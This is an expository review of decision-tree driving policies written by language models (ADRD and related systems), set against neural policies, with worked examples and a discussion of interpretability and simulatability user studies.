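# Decision-tree driving policies written by language models: what experts can check, compared with neural networks

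## Two kinds of driving policy and the argument for the readable one

A driving policy is the part of an automated car's software that turns what the car knows about its surroundings into a manoeuvre, such as holding the lane, slowing down or overtaking. Most developers now make it a neural network, a large set of numbers adjusted in training until the car drives well. The older way is to write rules that an engineer can read. *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model, an AI system that produces text and code on request, to write these rules. They form a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests that ends in an action. Supporters of this approach say that an expert can audit and repair such a tree, and that nobody can do the same with a network. This argument combines several claims, about what people can predict, what faults they notice, what a machine can prove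 and what happens after an edit.

At each moment the policy receives an observation, the set of numbers that describes the situation, and returns an action. Researchers mostly study policies in a simulator, a program that moves virtual cars along a virtual road. Zeng and colleagues used a popular one called highway-env, where the observation can be a small table. According to the Farama Foundation's *Observations*, a page of the simulator's manual, each row holds one vehicle's position and speed, and the first row is always the car that the policy drives. In the manual's example, that car is at x = 5.0 and moving at 15.0 m/s. Another is at x = 13.0, 4 m to the side, moving at 13.5 m/s, so it is 8 m ahead and the gap is closing at 1.5 m/s. By default the table leaves out vehicles behind the car, so a policy that relies on it has no information about them.

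The actions are just as plain. The Farama Foundation's *Actions* lists five: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, go faster, go slower, and carry on. The policy sets a target lane and a target speed, and separate low-level controllers adjust the steering and throttle to reach them. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, the policy acts once a second and the target speeds are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 m/s. "Go slower" therefore lowers the target speed by 5 m/s, or has no effect if the target is already 20 m/s.

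A policy, then, is a function from observations to actions. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. An ordinary decision tree is the simple case where one action has probability 1 and the rest have 0. To get a neural policy, engineers often use reinforcement learning: the network drives in the simulator, a scoring rule gives a numerical reward R after each action, and training shifts the network's numbers toward whatever earns more. In symbols, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

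Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t),

summed over the time steps t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in that sum rewards a policy for being intelligible.

### Where the policy sits in a car

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical arrangement as a pipeline. Sensors collect raw data. A perception module detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and a prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. A planning module then works out a safe and comfortable path, which the control layer converts into steering, throttle and braking. The policies discussed here handle the top level of planning by choosing the manoeuvre, which lower-level software carries out. A tree can test the gap to the car ahead only because the perception module has already measured it, and if that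 measurement is wrong, even a readable tree will act on the wrong number.

Some cars do not keep these stages separate. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines end-to-end driving as optimising the whole mapping from inputs to driving as one learned system, which may still contain recognisable intermediate stages. Nebot and Berrio Perez identify the turning point as Tesla's 2024 software, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a design between the two. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large driving model that keeps explicit representations of objects and road layout alongside its learned ones, and a separate layer in the car that checks each path the model proposes. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo,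 2026) objects to a purely end-to-end design because it is hard to understand how such a system reaches its decisions.

Readable rules therefore go against the trend. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider it impractical to hand-code a rule for every odd situation, because there is no end to them. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls for a move away from decision trees and "if this, then that" structures altogether. Zeng and colleagues accept that rules used to require too much expert labour and adapted poorly to complex traffic, but argue that a language model already has broad knowledge of the world and can write and revise the rules itself. That addresses the labour problem, but it is less clear that it addresses Ullrich and colleagues' objection, which is to the form of the rules and would apply whoever wrote them.

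### One small tree, and the same decision as a network

For example, a decision tree could have three inputs: g, the gap to the car ahead in metres; c, the closing speed in metres per second; and l, the gap to the nearest car ahead in the left lane.

```
if g < 25:
    if l > 30:   change to the left lane
    else:        slow down
else:
    if c > 5:    slow down
    else:        speed up
```

The tree has four paths and a depth of 2, which means the longest path from the first test to an action has two tests.

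Suppose g = 18, c = 3 and l = 42. The gap ahead is under 25 m, so the policy next checks the left lane. The gap there is over 30 m, so the car changes lane, and the policy never checks the closing speed. Now suppose g = 40, c = 7 and l = 12. The gap ahead is at least 25 m, so the policy next checks the closing speed. It is over 5 m/s, so the car slows down, whatever the gap in the left lane. In both cases, the tests in the trace fully explain the action.

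A small neural network can make the same two decisions. The one below has two intermediate units. Each computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. The weights here are invented for the example; training would normally set them.

```
h1 = max(0, -0.10g + 0.20c + 0.05l + 1.0)
h2 = max(0,  0.05g + 0.30c - 0.02l + 0.1)

change left:   1.2h1 - 0.4h2 + 0.1
slow down:     0.3h1 + 0.5h2 - 0.2
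speed up:     -0.6h1 + 0.1h2 + 0.8
```

The car takes the action with the highest score. For the first input, h1 is 1.90 and h2 is 1.06, which gives scores of 1.96 for changing lane, 0.90 for slowing down and −0.23 for speeding up. For the second, h1 is 0 and h2 is 3.96, and the scores, in the same order, are −1.48, 1.78 and 1.20. The car therefore changes lane on the first input and slows down on the second, as it does with the tree.

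But no number in the network corresponds to the tree's 25 m threshold. Every input enters both sums, and both sums enter every score. On an open road, with g = 100, c = 0 and l = 100, the tree speeds up. The network scores slowing down at 1.35 and speeding up at 1.11, so it brakes unnecessarily, and a reader has to do the arithmetic to find this out. Training would probably correct such a crude mistake. This network has 17 numbers. The neural policy that Zeng and colleagues used for comparison has two layers of 128 units, with 16,384 weights between those layers alone, and its input covers the car and up to seven neighbours.

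### A readable policy and an added explanation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two ways to make a model easier to understand. Transparency concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation concerns what else one can learn from it. The small tree is transparent, but the network in practice is not. An engineer could add post-hoc explanations to the network, such as a heat map of the parts of a camera image that mattered to its decision, a sentence of justification, or a surrogate tree (a tree trained to imitate the network).

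*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the best-known argument for transparency. An explanation of a black box is a second model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, the black box would be unnecessary, so an explanation kept alongside a black box must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases make up the 10%. Even an explanation that agrees closely can misdescribe how the black box works, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's example is the prediction of re-arrest. Most such models use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data, so an explanation could imitate one of them well by citing race, even though the model does not use race. An engineer looking for a fault also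 has two models to troubleshoot.

Engineers routinely rely on approximations when they know how large the errors are and where they occur, so it is a bit hasty to conclude that a surrogate should not be trusted because it is sometimes wrong. Rudin's point is still strong for driving, because a surrogate has the fewest examples to learn from in rare situations, where a mistake is also likely to hurt someone.

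Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring tool that uses more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped the team correct the data. The claim holds mostly for structured data with meaningful features, such as gaps and closing speeds. Camera pixels mostly don't qualify, although Rudin describes image-recognition networks with some readability built in. Rudin's evidence also concerns single predictions, whereas a driving policy acts repeatedly in traffic that its own actions change. The argument is a good reason to try readable driving policies, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work.

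The worry about explanations applies to recent driving systems called vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write out some reasoning ("a pedestrian is crossing, so slow down") and then produce a path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on this reasoning. They kept the scene fixed, changed the meaning of the reasoning (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right") and had the model compute its path again. Because any change of wording might affect the path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Across four models, changing the meaning moved the path only a little compared with blanking the camera images.

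Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at the action. They had a person compare one driving model's written reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. The predicted paths often improved where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. Training can strengthen the link between reasoning and action somewhat. When Foutter and colleagues rewarded consistency between scene, reasoning and action, their faithfulness score rose by 4% and 18% over two other training methods. They concede that a model could still write a fully consistent account and compute its path in some other way. These results are a problem for explanations generally, because even these models, which write their reasoning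 before they produce the path, may not be describing how they chose it.

The same tree can fall on either side of Lipton's distinction, depending on whether the tree or the network drives the car. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) presents a method called VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural policy and then uses the tree as the policy. Paleja and colleagues object that such trees only approximate the network. That is true, and it matters if the network still drives the car. If the tree replaces the network, its differences from the network may make the driving better or worse, but a person who reads the tree is reading the policy that drives the car.

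### The argument in premises

Zeng and colleagues argue for using decision trees written by LLMs in driving. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) makes a similar argument for control programs in general, on the grounds that neural policies "resist interpretation and verification". Stated in full, the argument for driving has six premises.

1. The text that a person reads is the text that runs. The language model finishes its work before the car sets off, and the car executes the program it has written.
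2. A person can predict the policy's actions. Given an observation, a reader can follow the tests by hand to the action the car will take, a property that Lipton calls simulatability.
3. A person can find the policy's faults. Zeng and colleagues hold that experts can easily read a diagram of the tree and spot "potential logical vulnerabilities" in it.
4. A machine can prove things about the policy, for instance that it never speeds up when the gap is below some limit. Paleja and colleagues argue that a computer can verify their own trees, which come from reinforcement learning, in linear time: doubling the size of the problem only doubles the work.
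5. A person can correct the policy. An expert can change a threshold, or the plain-language driving rule (the tactic) from which the language model wrote the code. Nobody can easily do the equivalent with a network's weights.
6. The policy drives well enough. In highway-env, Zeng and colleagues' trees went longer without a crash, on average, than their neural policy.

If all six premises hold, an expert has good reason to prefer the tree. But some can hold while others fail. A reader may be able to trace any input and still overlook the one that leads to a crash, or may find the fault and repair it badly. Good driving has little to do with readability, but nobody would put a car that drives badly on the road, even if the other five premises held. Zeng and colleagues measured how well their trees drive. They ran no experiment in which people predicted, criticised or edited one, so the evidence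 on those points has to come mostly from other kinds of tree, program and specification.

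## How a language model writes a driving tree

Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University built ADRD, a system in which a language model writes a driving tree, a simulator tests it, and the language model revises it after a crash. The final tree is an ordinary Python function that drives the car on its own.

### The writing loop

The loop starts with an information module, which describes in English the number and width of the lanes, the car's position and speed, and the traffic rules. Zeng and colleagues take measurements of this kind as given.

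The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then works in three roles, each with its own prompt. As Planner, it writes the tactics, which are driving rules in plain language. The prompt sets a driving style, such as conservative or aggressive. The conservative version ranks the actions: keep going or slow down first, change lane if necessary, and speed up or overtake only when everything else is safe. The prompt also includes a warning that the simulator has no braking action and that "go slower" cannot take the car below 20 m/s, so the Planner should consider another lane when slowing down would not prevent a crash. For each tactic, the Planner writes a name, the condition for using it, its priority and the steps to carry out.

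As Coder, the language model translates all the tactics into one Python function, `on_step(observation)`. The simulator calls this function once per simulated second, and the function returns one of the simulator's five actions: LANE_LEFT, LANE_RIGHT, FASTER, SLOWER or IDLE (carry on).

If the car crashes, the language model takes the role of Summarizer. It receives the recent paths of the car and its neighbours, together with the tactics and the code, and must attribute the crash to either the tactics or the code. Its prompt lists typical faults, such as tactics that are too aggressive, contradict each other or miss an important condition, and code that gets a safety check wrong or overlooks an edge case. The Summarizer's advice goes back to the Planner or the Coder along with the earlier attempt, and the loop repeats. The Coder must return the complete function every time, even for a small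 repair.

Zeng and colleagues do not report how often the Summarizer correctly identifies the cause of a crash. A more basic limit is that it works only from crash reports, so a dangerous rule that causes no crash during the test drives stays in the tree.

*RL-LLM-DT* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which Zeng and colleagues cite as a precedent, applied a similar method to the game of curling. A language model again wrote a tactic and then code. The researchers then trained a neural network to beat the resulting tree and gave the language model records of the games the tree lost. This is a tougher test than ADRD's because the network searches for weaknesses, whereas ADRD relies on whatever crashes occur in its simulated traffic. After two rounds of revision, the curling tree ranked first of 34 programs on a public competition site, ahead of a tree the same group had earlier refined by hand.

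Zeng and colleagues' other precedent is *LLM-SMAC*, in which Deng, Ma and colleagues used a language model to write trees that control a team of fighting units in the video game StarCraft II. An earlier version of that work, *A New Approach to Solving SMAC Task* (2024), reports that the trees also worked unchanged in similar battles. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) points out that these trees are centralised and rely on global information about the battle. A car, by contrast, has only the information its own sensors pick up.

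### Following one tactic into code

Zeng and colleagues print one tactic in detail, "Active Lane Change Operation". It applies when the car ahead is much closer than the safe distance and the gap is closing quickly. In paraphrase, its steps are:

1. Look for enough space in a neighbouring lane. If the car is not in the leftmost lane, give priority to the left; otherwise, consider the right.
2. Check that the change would be safe, given the speeds of other vehicles and any other hazards.
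3. If it is safe, change lane immediately.
4. If it is not, slow down, following a separate tactic called "Conservative Deceleration".

The paper shows its finished trees as diagrams and includes no generated Python, so the function below and its numbers are an invented example of what a Coder might produce from this tactic. Gaps are in metres and the closing speed is in metres per second.

```
def on_step(obs):
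    if obs.gap < 25 and obs.closing > 3:
        if not obs.in_leftmost_lane:
            if obs.left_gap > 30:
                return LANE_LEFT
        elif obs.right_gap > 30:
            return LANE_RIGHT
        return SLOWER
    return IDLE
```

This looks like a fair translation, but the tactic contains no numbers. "Much closer than the safe distance" has become 25 m, "closing quickly" has become 3 m/s, and "enough space" has become 30 m. These choices determine when the car changes lane, and a person who approves the tactic has not seen them.

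The word "otherwise" in step 1 is also ambiguous. Suppose the car is in a middle lane, 20 m behind another car and closing at 4 m/s. The next car in the left lane is only 12 m ahead, and the right lane is clear for 80 m. Many people would take the tactic to mean the car should now try the right lane. The function follows another defensible reading, in which the car checks the right lane only when it is already in the leftmost lane, so here it returns SLOWER.

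The function omits most of step 2. It checks the distance to the next car in the left lane but not its speed. If that car is 35 m ahead and 10 m/s slower, the function still returns LANE_LEFT, and the two cars will meet in 3.5 seconds unless one of them changes speed. A vehicle approaching quickly from behind is a bigger problem. The simulator's default observation leaves out vehicles behind the car, so no function that relies on it could carry out this part of step 2.

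An ADRD policy therefore comes with two readable texts, the tactic and the code, but only the code controls the car. The tactic is much easier to read, especially for a traffic expert who doesn't program. Zeng and colleagues consider this an advantage because the expert can see and change the intermediate step. But an expert who checks only the tactic is checking a description of the policy, much like someone who reads a surrogate tree while a neural network controls the car.

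### When the tactic and the code disagree

The best published examples of such disagreement come from the curling project. The starting tactic was to throw to the centre if the opponent had no stones on the ice, and otherwise to hit an opponent's stone. The Coder wrote both moves and added one that the tactic did not mention, which protects the team's own stones when there is no clear shot. Lin and colleagues regard this as an improvement, and in curling it may well be. But a similar addition to a driving tree would give the car a manoeuvre that nobody could have found by reading the tactic.

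The revised tactics were vaguer, and the Coder filled the gaps with guesses. One tactic was to use the last stone to protect a lead. The code protects stone 0, and a comment beside that line states the assumption that stone 0 is the closest one. If the program stores the stones in some other order, the code protects the wrong stone. The tactic doesn't mention this assumption.

In the last round, the language model added an instruction to the tactic: always consider a possible hit or block on the next turn before throwing to the centre. Only the comments in the code changed. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that the language model had run out of useful advice, and they stopped the loop. The result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to correct a driving policy through its tactics, since an expert could add a sensible safety rule, see it in the new tactic and still get a car that drives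 exactly as before.

These few printed examples come from one game, so we can't tell from them how often the two texts disagree. Newer language models probably make fewer plain coding mistakes than those of 2024, but however well they code, someone still has to pick a number for "enough space".

The two texts can also agree and both be wrong. In *LaMPilot*, Ma, Cui and colleagues (2023) had a language model write a short driving program for each instruction from a passenger. In their worked example, the passenger wants to overtake the car in front using the right lane. Both cars are travelling at 31.1 m/s, 44.9 m apart. The language model first writes a seven-step plan and then the program, and both set the target speed for overtaking to 1.5 times the other car's speed, which is 46.7 m/s, or 168 km/h. Ma and colleagues built safety rules into the functions that the program calls, and these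 may well prevent the car from driving that fast, but a reader would have to open the functions to find out, because the program only calls them by name. The program's check that the right lane is safe to enter is also just a single call, to `is_safe_enter`.

This example shows one benefit of readability, since anyone with a calculator can find the excessive speed in a minute. It also shows that the text to audit includes every function the tree relies on, as well as the tree itself.

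### What the evidence for readability consists of

Zeng and colleagues list interpretability among ADRD's advantages over reinforcement learning and other systems based on language models. They support this claim with one comparison, some diagrams and an argument.

The comparison shows a single motorway scene. The neural policy moves from the third lane to the fourth, which Zeng and colleagues consider more dangerous, while ADRD's policy stays in a suitable lane and follows the traffic. They describe ADRD's behaviour as closer to how people drive. That may be right, but an observer could see the same difference by watching the cars, without reading either policy. One scene also cannot show how often the policies differ in this way.

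One diagram shows a finished tree, with some numbers left out to keep the structure clear. Two others compare a conservative tree with an aggressive one, and the conservative tree is shallower and simpler. Trees for denser traffic are much larger. The diagrams show that the policy has a form a person can follow, at least when the tree is small.

The argument that experts can read and repair such a tree is plausible, but no experts took part in the study.

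In at least one case, people found a fault by reading a driving policy that a language model had written. The case comes from *LangProp* (Ishida, Corrado and colleagues, 2024), a project of the driving company Wayve and the University of Oxford. LangProp did something very similar to the work of Zeng and colleagues about a year and a half earlier, though they believe theirs is the first to combine language models with rule-based driving decisions. LangProp's language model wrote Python policies for CARLA, a 3D driving simulator. The system scored several candidate programs, kept the best, and sent each of those back to the language model with the cases that program had handled worst. As in ADRD, the language model played no part once the car was driving.

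Some of these programs learned only from recordings of a good hand-written driving program, and a common fault among them was that the car stood still until time ran out. When Ishida and colleagues read the code, they found a rule that set the speed to zero whenever it was already close to zero. The rule did well on the recordings, because a car that is standing still is usually still standing a moment later. On the road, it meant that a stopped car would never start again. Neural networks trained on recordings often develop the same fault, but engineers have to infer the cause from the car's behaviour.

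This is good evidence that readable code helps with diagnosis. But the researchers already knew that something was wrong and roughly when it happened, so they could go straight to the lines that set the speed. An auditor who reads a policy before any failure doesn't have that information. Ishida and colleagues also fixed the problem by letting the programs learn from their own driving, where standing still for ever earned a poor score, rather than by editing the code by hand.

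Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give similar evidence in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their system uses a planner, a coder and a summarizer, as ADRD does, though the paper does not cite ADRD. The trees play a cooking game in which two partners make soup. One tree predicts what the partner will do next, and another uses the prediction to choose an action. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well, a safeguard that Zeng and colleagues do not describe for ADRD.

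In their example, an early tree sent the player to fetch a dish whenever soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. The tree's explicit structure helped the summarizer, itself a language model, find the responsible branch in the record of play and propose a narrower condition. After this and other repairs, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7. Zhang and colleagues also recruited 20 volunteers, who played the game alongside the finished policy while the researchers recorded the team's score. The researchers did not ask them to read a tree or predict what it would do.

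### How long the language model stays involved

In ADRD and LangProp the language model finishes its work before the car sets off, but other driving systems keep it involved for longer.

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which ADRD uses as a comparison system in its tests, consults the language model for every decision. The system describes the current scene in words and searches a memory for the most similar past scenes, each stored with the reasoning that led to a good decision. It puts these into a prompt, and the language model reasons step by step and chooses an action. After a crash, the language model works out which decision was wrong and stores a corrected version. The memory starts with five examples written by people. In tests of up to 30 decisions, the system typically crashed within the first five when it had no memory and got past 25 when it had 40 stored experiences.

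DiLu writes out its reasons for each decision, so in a sense it is very readable. But its policy is the language model together with its memory, so no text fixes in advance what the car will do, and an auditor who has read its past reasons may still not know how it will act next. DiLu is also slow. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, it took 12 to 14 seconds per decision in a simulation where the policy acts once a second, while their tree took less than a millionth of a second.

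LaMPilot is in between. Its program is ordinary code that runs without further help, but the language model writes it only after the passenger has spoken, so an expert has no time to review it. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a store of rules before driving and add to it whenever the car meets a scene that no stored rule covers well.

| System | When the language model works | What a person can read beforehand | What chooses the action |
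|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu (Wen and colleagues) | At every decision | Stored experiences | The language model |
| LaMPilot (Ma and colleagues) | At every instruction | The functions that programs may call | A newly written program |
| LangProp (Ishida and colleagues) | Before driving | The whole program | The program |
| ADRD (Zeng and colleagues) | Before driving | Tactics and the whole program | The program |
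| REINS (Cui and colleagues) | Before driving and in unfamiliar scenes | The rules written so far | Learned models that weigh the rules |

REINS uses the same five actions as ADRD, and its rules are as clear as those in a decision tree. One rule allows a lane change if the gap in the target lane is over 30 m and the time to collision is over 5 seconds. This would block the dangerous lane change in the invented function above, where the gap was 35 m but the time to collision was only 3.5 seconds. Cui and colleagues also calibrate the numerical limits against driving data, which is a better source than a language model's guess.

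However, the rules do not drive the car by themselves. Several can apply at once, and a neural network scores how relevant each one is and how strongly it supports its action. If the rules for one action have scores f₁, f₂ and so on, the system ranks that action in proportion to

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…

Suppose two rules for slowing down have scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and one rule for changing lanes has a score of 0.65. Slowing down gets a combined score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, which is higher than the lane change's score, although the lane-change rule has the highest score of any single rule. A second learned model then predicts the next few moments for each of the leading actions, and the system picks the action with the best predicted outcome, which could still be the lane change. A person who has read all three rules cannot work out the action without running both models.

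The rules also change while the system is in use. Over 1,000 simulated motorway drives, the store grew from 88 rules to 145. The system called the language model in 70% of scenes in the first quarter of those drives and in about 13% in the last. When the store could grow, the car collided in 5.67% of drives, compared with 9.63% when Cui and colleagues froze the original store. A manual audit found 54 of the 57 new rules consistent with driving guidelines and the other three too specific. This is more human review than ADRD's trees have had, but the audit judged each rule separately, while the car acts on their combined scores. An expert who had approved the original store before the first drive would have read only about 60% of the rules in use by the end.

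## Whether a person can predict what the policy will do

A readable driving policy should at least be simulatable. In Lipton's strict definition, this means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. What counts as reasonable varies from person to person, but only within limits. Researchers have tested how well volunteers can simulate several kinds of decision tree. None of those trees came from a language model, so applying the results to ADRD's trees requires some caution.

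### Tracing one action and reading the whole policy

Lipton points out that simulatability in a tree can mean being able to trace one action, which requires only the tests on a single path, or being able to read the whole policy, which requires every test in the tree.

Reading a whole tree takes longer than tracing one action, and the gap grows quickly with depth. A balanced tree of depth 10 has ten tests on every path, with 1,024 paths and 1,023 tests in total. If a person needs five seconds per test, tracing one action takes 50 seconds, while reading every test once takes about 85 minutes. Another level of tests would add five seconds to the trace and double the reading time. Some deep trees are much smaller. A list of ten rules, where the car obeys the first rule that applies, also has a depth of 10 but contains only ten tests.

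A person predicting a neural network's output can't skip parts of the calculation, as they can with a decision tree, because every input passes through the whole network. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need nearly 23 hours to work through the 16,384 weights between the two layers of Zeng and colleagues' neural policy, and the result would cover one second of driving.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a very deep tree could be less transparent than a compact network. A compact network does take less reading, since the small example network earlier had only 17 numbers, compared with 1,023 tests in a deep tree. But a person who has read all 17 numbers still knows very little about how the car drives. Each path in a tree is a complete rule for some set of situations, so someone who has read a tenth of a deep tree knows exactly what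 the car does in the situations that tenth covers. Paleja and colleagues similarly say that their own trees may be hard for ordinary users to interpret when large, but that an expert can still interpret the part that deals with a particular range of inputs.

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests that a tree people can take in as a whole should have a maximum depth of 2, with four leaves (a leaf is the end of a path, where the action is). The small driving tree in the first section is that size. The paper supports this limit only by appealing generally to the limits of human cognition, and an experienced programmer could probably take in a larger tree. Even if the true limit is several times higher, few useful driving trees will fall below it, so in practice most people will trace individual actions instead of taking in the whole tree.

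A computer can run either kind of policy and print the action at once, but tracing the action by hand also shows what would have changed it. In the small driving tree, a car 18 m behind another moves left if the gap in the left lane is 42 m. Anyone who has followed that path also knows that the car would slow down if the gap were 29 m.

There is some evidence that people can use a model in this way. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a user study in which people either worked out a model's output from scratch or answered a "what if" question about a changed input. The "what if" questions took much less time with every type of model. People generally took longer as the number of operations increased. Neural networks took noticeably longer to work through than decision trees or logistic regression (a weighted sum that the model converts into a probability),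 sometimes more than 30 minutes.

### Volunteers and a driving policy

The closest evidence on driving comes from Paleja and colleagues, who tested their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, or ICCTs, with 34 people. While a path in an ADRD tree ends in a named action, an ICCT path usually ends in a formula. In an ICCT that lands a simulated spacecraft, one path sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. At an angle of 0.1, the settings are 0.41 and 0.48. To predict an ICCT's output, a participant therefore has to follow the tests and then do some arithmetic.

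The study was an online survey in which each participant worked with three formats: an ICCT drawn as a tree, a text version and a neural network. Paleja and colleagues made the text version by turning each leaf of a tree into a short passage that stated the conditions on the path and then the resulting formula. For each format, participants received three sets of input values, one after another, and calculated the acceleration and the lane change for each set, which gave a score out of six.

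Each participant saw one of two driving settings. In the first, the car drives on a multi-lane ring road and tries to keep the traffic flowing. In the second, based on a stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, the car joins from a ramp and has to leave by a later exit. The motorway policy has 19 inputs, including the distance and speed of the nearest cars ahead and behind in each of four lanes. Some participants also saw a picture of the traffic.

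Participants calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's (p < .05). They were also faster with the tree and the text than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < .001 for each). The pattern was the same in both settings. Paleja and colleagues give significance levels in the text but show the average scores and times only in charts. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may be too small to matter to an auditor. Accuracy has the weakest statistical support, which is unfortunate because an auditor can't use a wrong prediction, however quickly or confidently it was made.

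The tree and the text did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that people who dislike diagrams could use text instead. The text in this study contained every threshold and formula in the tree, so the result is not evidence that they could work from ADRD's tactics.

Participants did not improve with practice. They were most accurate and fastest on the first of the three inputs, whichever format they used. Paleja and colleagues suggest that people got tired, or that the first input was easier because it came from early in the drive, when there were fewer cars. If tiredness is the reason, that is a problem for auditing, where a person might have to trace hundreds of cases.

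The picture of the traffic didn't help much either. People who saw it generally had slightly lower accuracy and gave slightly lower ratings. They took a little longer with the tree and the text, and less time with the network. The groups were small. If Paleja and colleagues divided the 34 participants evenly, only eight or nine people saw each combination of setting and picture. The picture may not have helped because the task required only arithmetic.

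Paleja and colleagues give the sizes of the policies they trained, but not of the ones in the survey. For the motorway, the trees had two to eight leaves and 15 to 69 parameters, while the networks had 46, 862 or 71,426 parameters. Nobody could work through 71,426 parameters by hand in an online survey, so participants probably saw the smallest network. The comparison would then be fairly even in size, because the tree with the highest driving score had 49 parameters. The tree's advantage would come from its structure, which lets a person ignore every path except one. For the ring road, the trained ICCTs had 16 leaves and a depth of 4, so the results probably apply to trees of about that size or smaller.

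The participants also had an easier task than an auditor. They received the input values, so they did not have to think of situations worth checking, or judge whether the resulting action was safe. Some of the motorway trees attempted unsafe lane changes in testing, and a participant who correctly predicted such a lane change would have been marked correct.

### Balancing a pole and playing Ms. Pac-Man

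*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier, smaller experiment by a team that included two of the ICCT researchers. It used the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The team gave 15 people a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. For each one, they predicted the action in five situations and then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale.

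Participants rated both the tree (t = 6.02) and the list (t = 4.24) well above the network, and made the five predictions faster with either one (z = −4.07 and −5.23). All four differences were significant at p < 0.0001. Silva and colleagues report only ratings and times, so the experiment does not show that people predicted the tree's actions more accurately.

Silva and colleagues had simplified the network's weights to make the calculation easier and less frustrating, which gave the network an advantage in the comparison. After the questionnaire, they showed participants the original network, and participants consistently said they would have given up if asked to use it, even though it had no hidden layer and was about as simple as a network can be. The result is good evidence that people dislike calculating a network by hand, but few engineers would audit one that way.

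Some policies from this project also contain parts that have no effect on the action. In the full cart-pole tree, two of the tests lead to the same action whether the answer is yes or no. In a rule list for landing a spacecraft, many of the later rules never affect the action because earlier ones always apply first. These parts add little or no work when a person traces a single action, but someone reading the whole policy has to work out that they are irrelevant.

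A larger and more recent study shows that a correct prediction can mean little. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a surrogate tree for a neural policy that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four situations, timed them, and had them rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The study included no network for comparison. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility and trust, but they report the answers, times and ratings only in charts.

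Another problem is that each question gives values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree that Qian and colleagues print starts with a test on feature 13, so nobody could answer the questions from it. The questions do fit an older tree for the same game, described in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025). That tree tests features 12, 4 and 2, with thresholds in the same range as the values in the questions. Participants probably saw this tree, or one very like it, and Qian and colleagues seem to have printed the wrong one.

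It is easy to work out which action the older tree will choose. Feature 12 is 6,892.513, below the threshold of 14,173.283. Feature 4 is 765.015, below 2,304.729, and feature 2 is 6,187.522, below 6,694.608, so the tree chooses action 7. A person can predict this without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man is about to run into a ghost, because the features are numbers with no known meaning that a neural network extracts from the screen. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

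Lipton calls the property missing here decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation should make sense by itself. The test "feature 12 is below 14,173.283" lacks this property, unlike a test such as "the gap ahead is under 25 m". Qian and colleagues' printed trees are also cut to a depth of 3 to make them legible, but the full trees played the game. A reader could therefore follow every test in a printed tree correctly and still predict the wrong action.

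### Measuring simulatability without people

Studies with volunteers are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used two measurements instead in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing that choice, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

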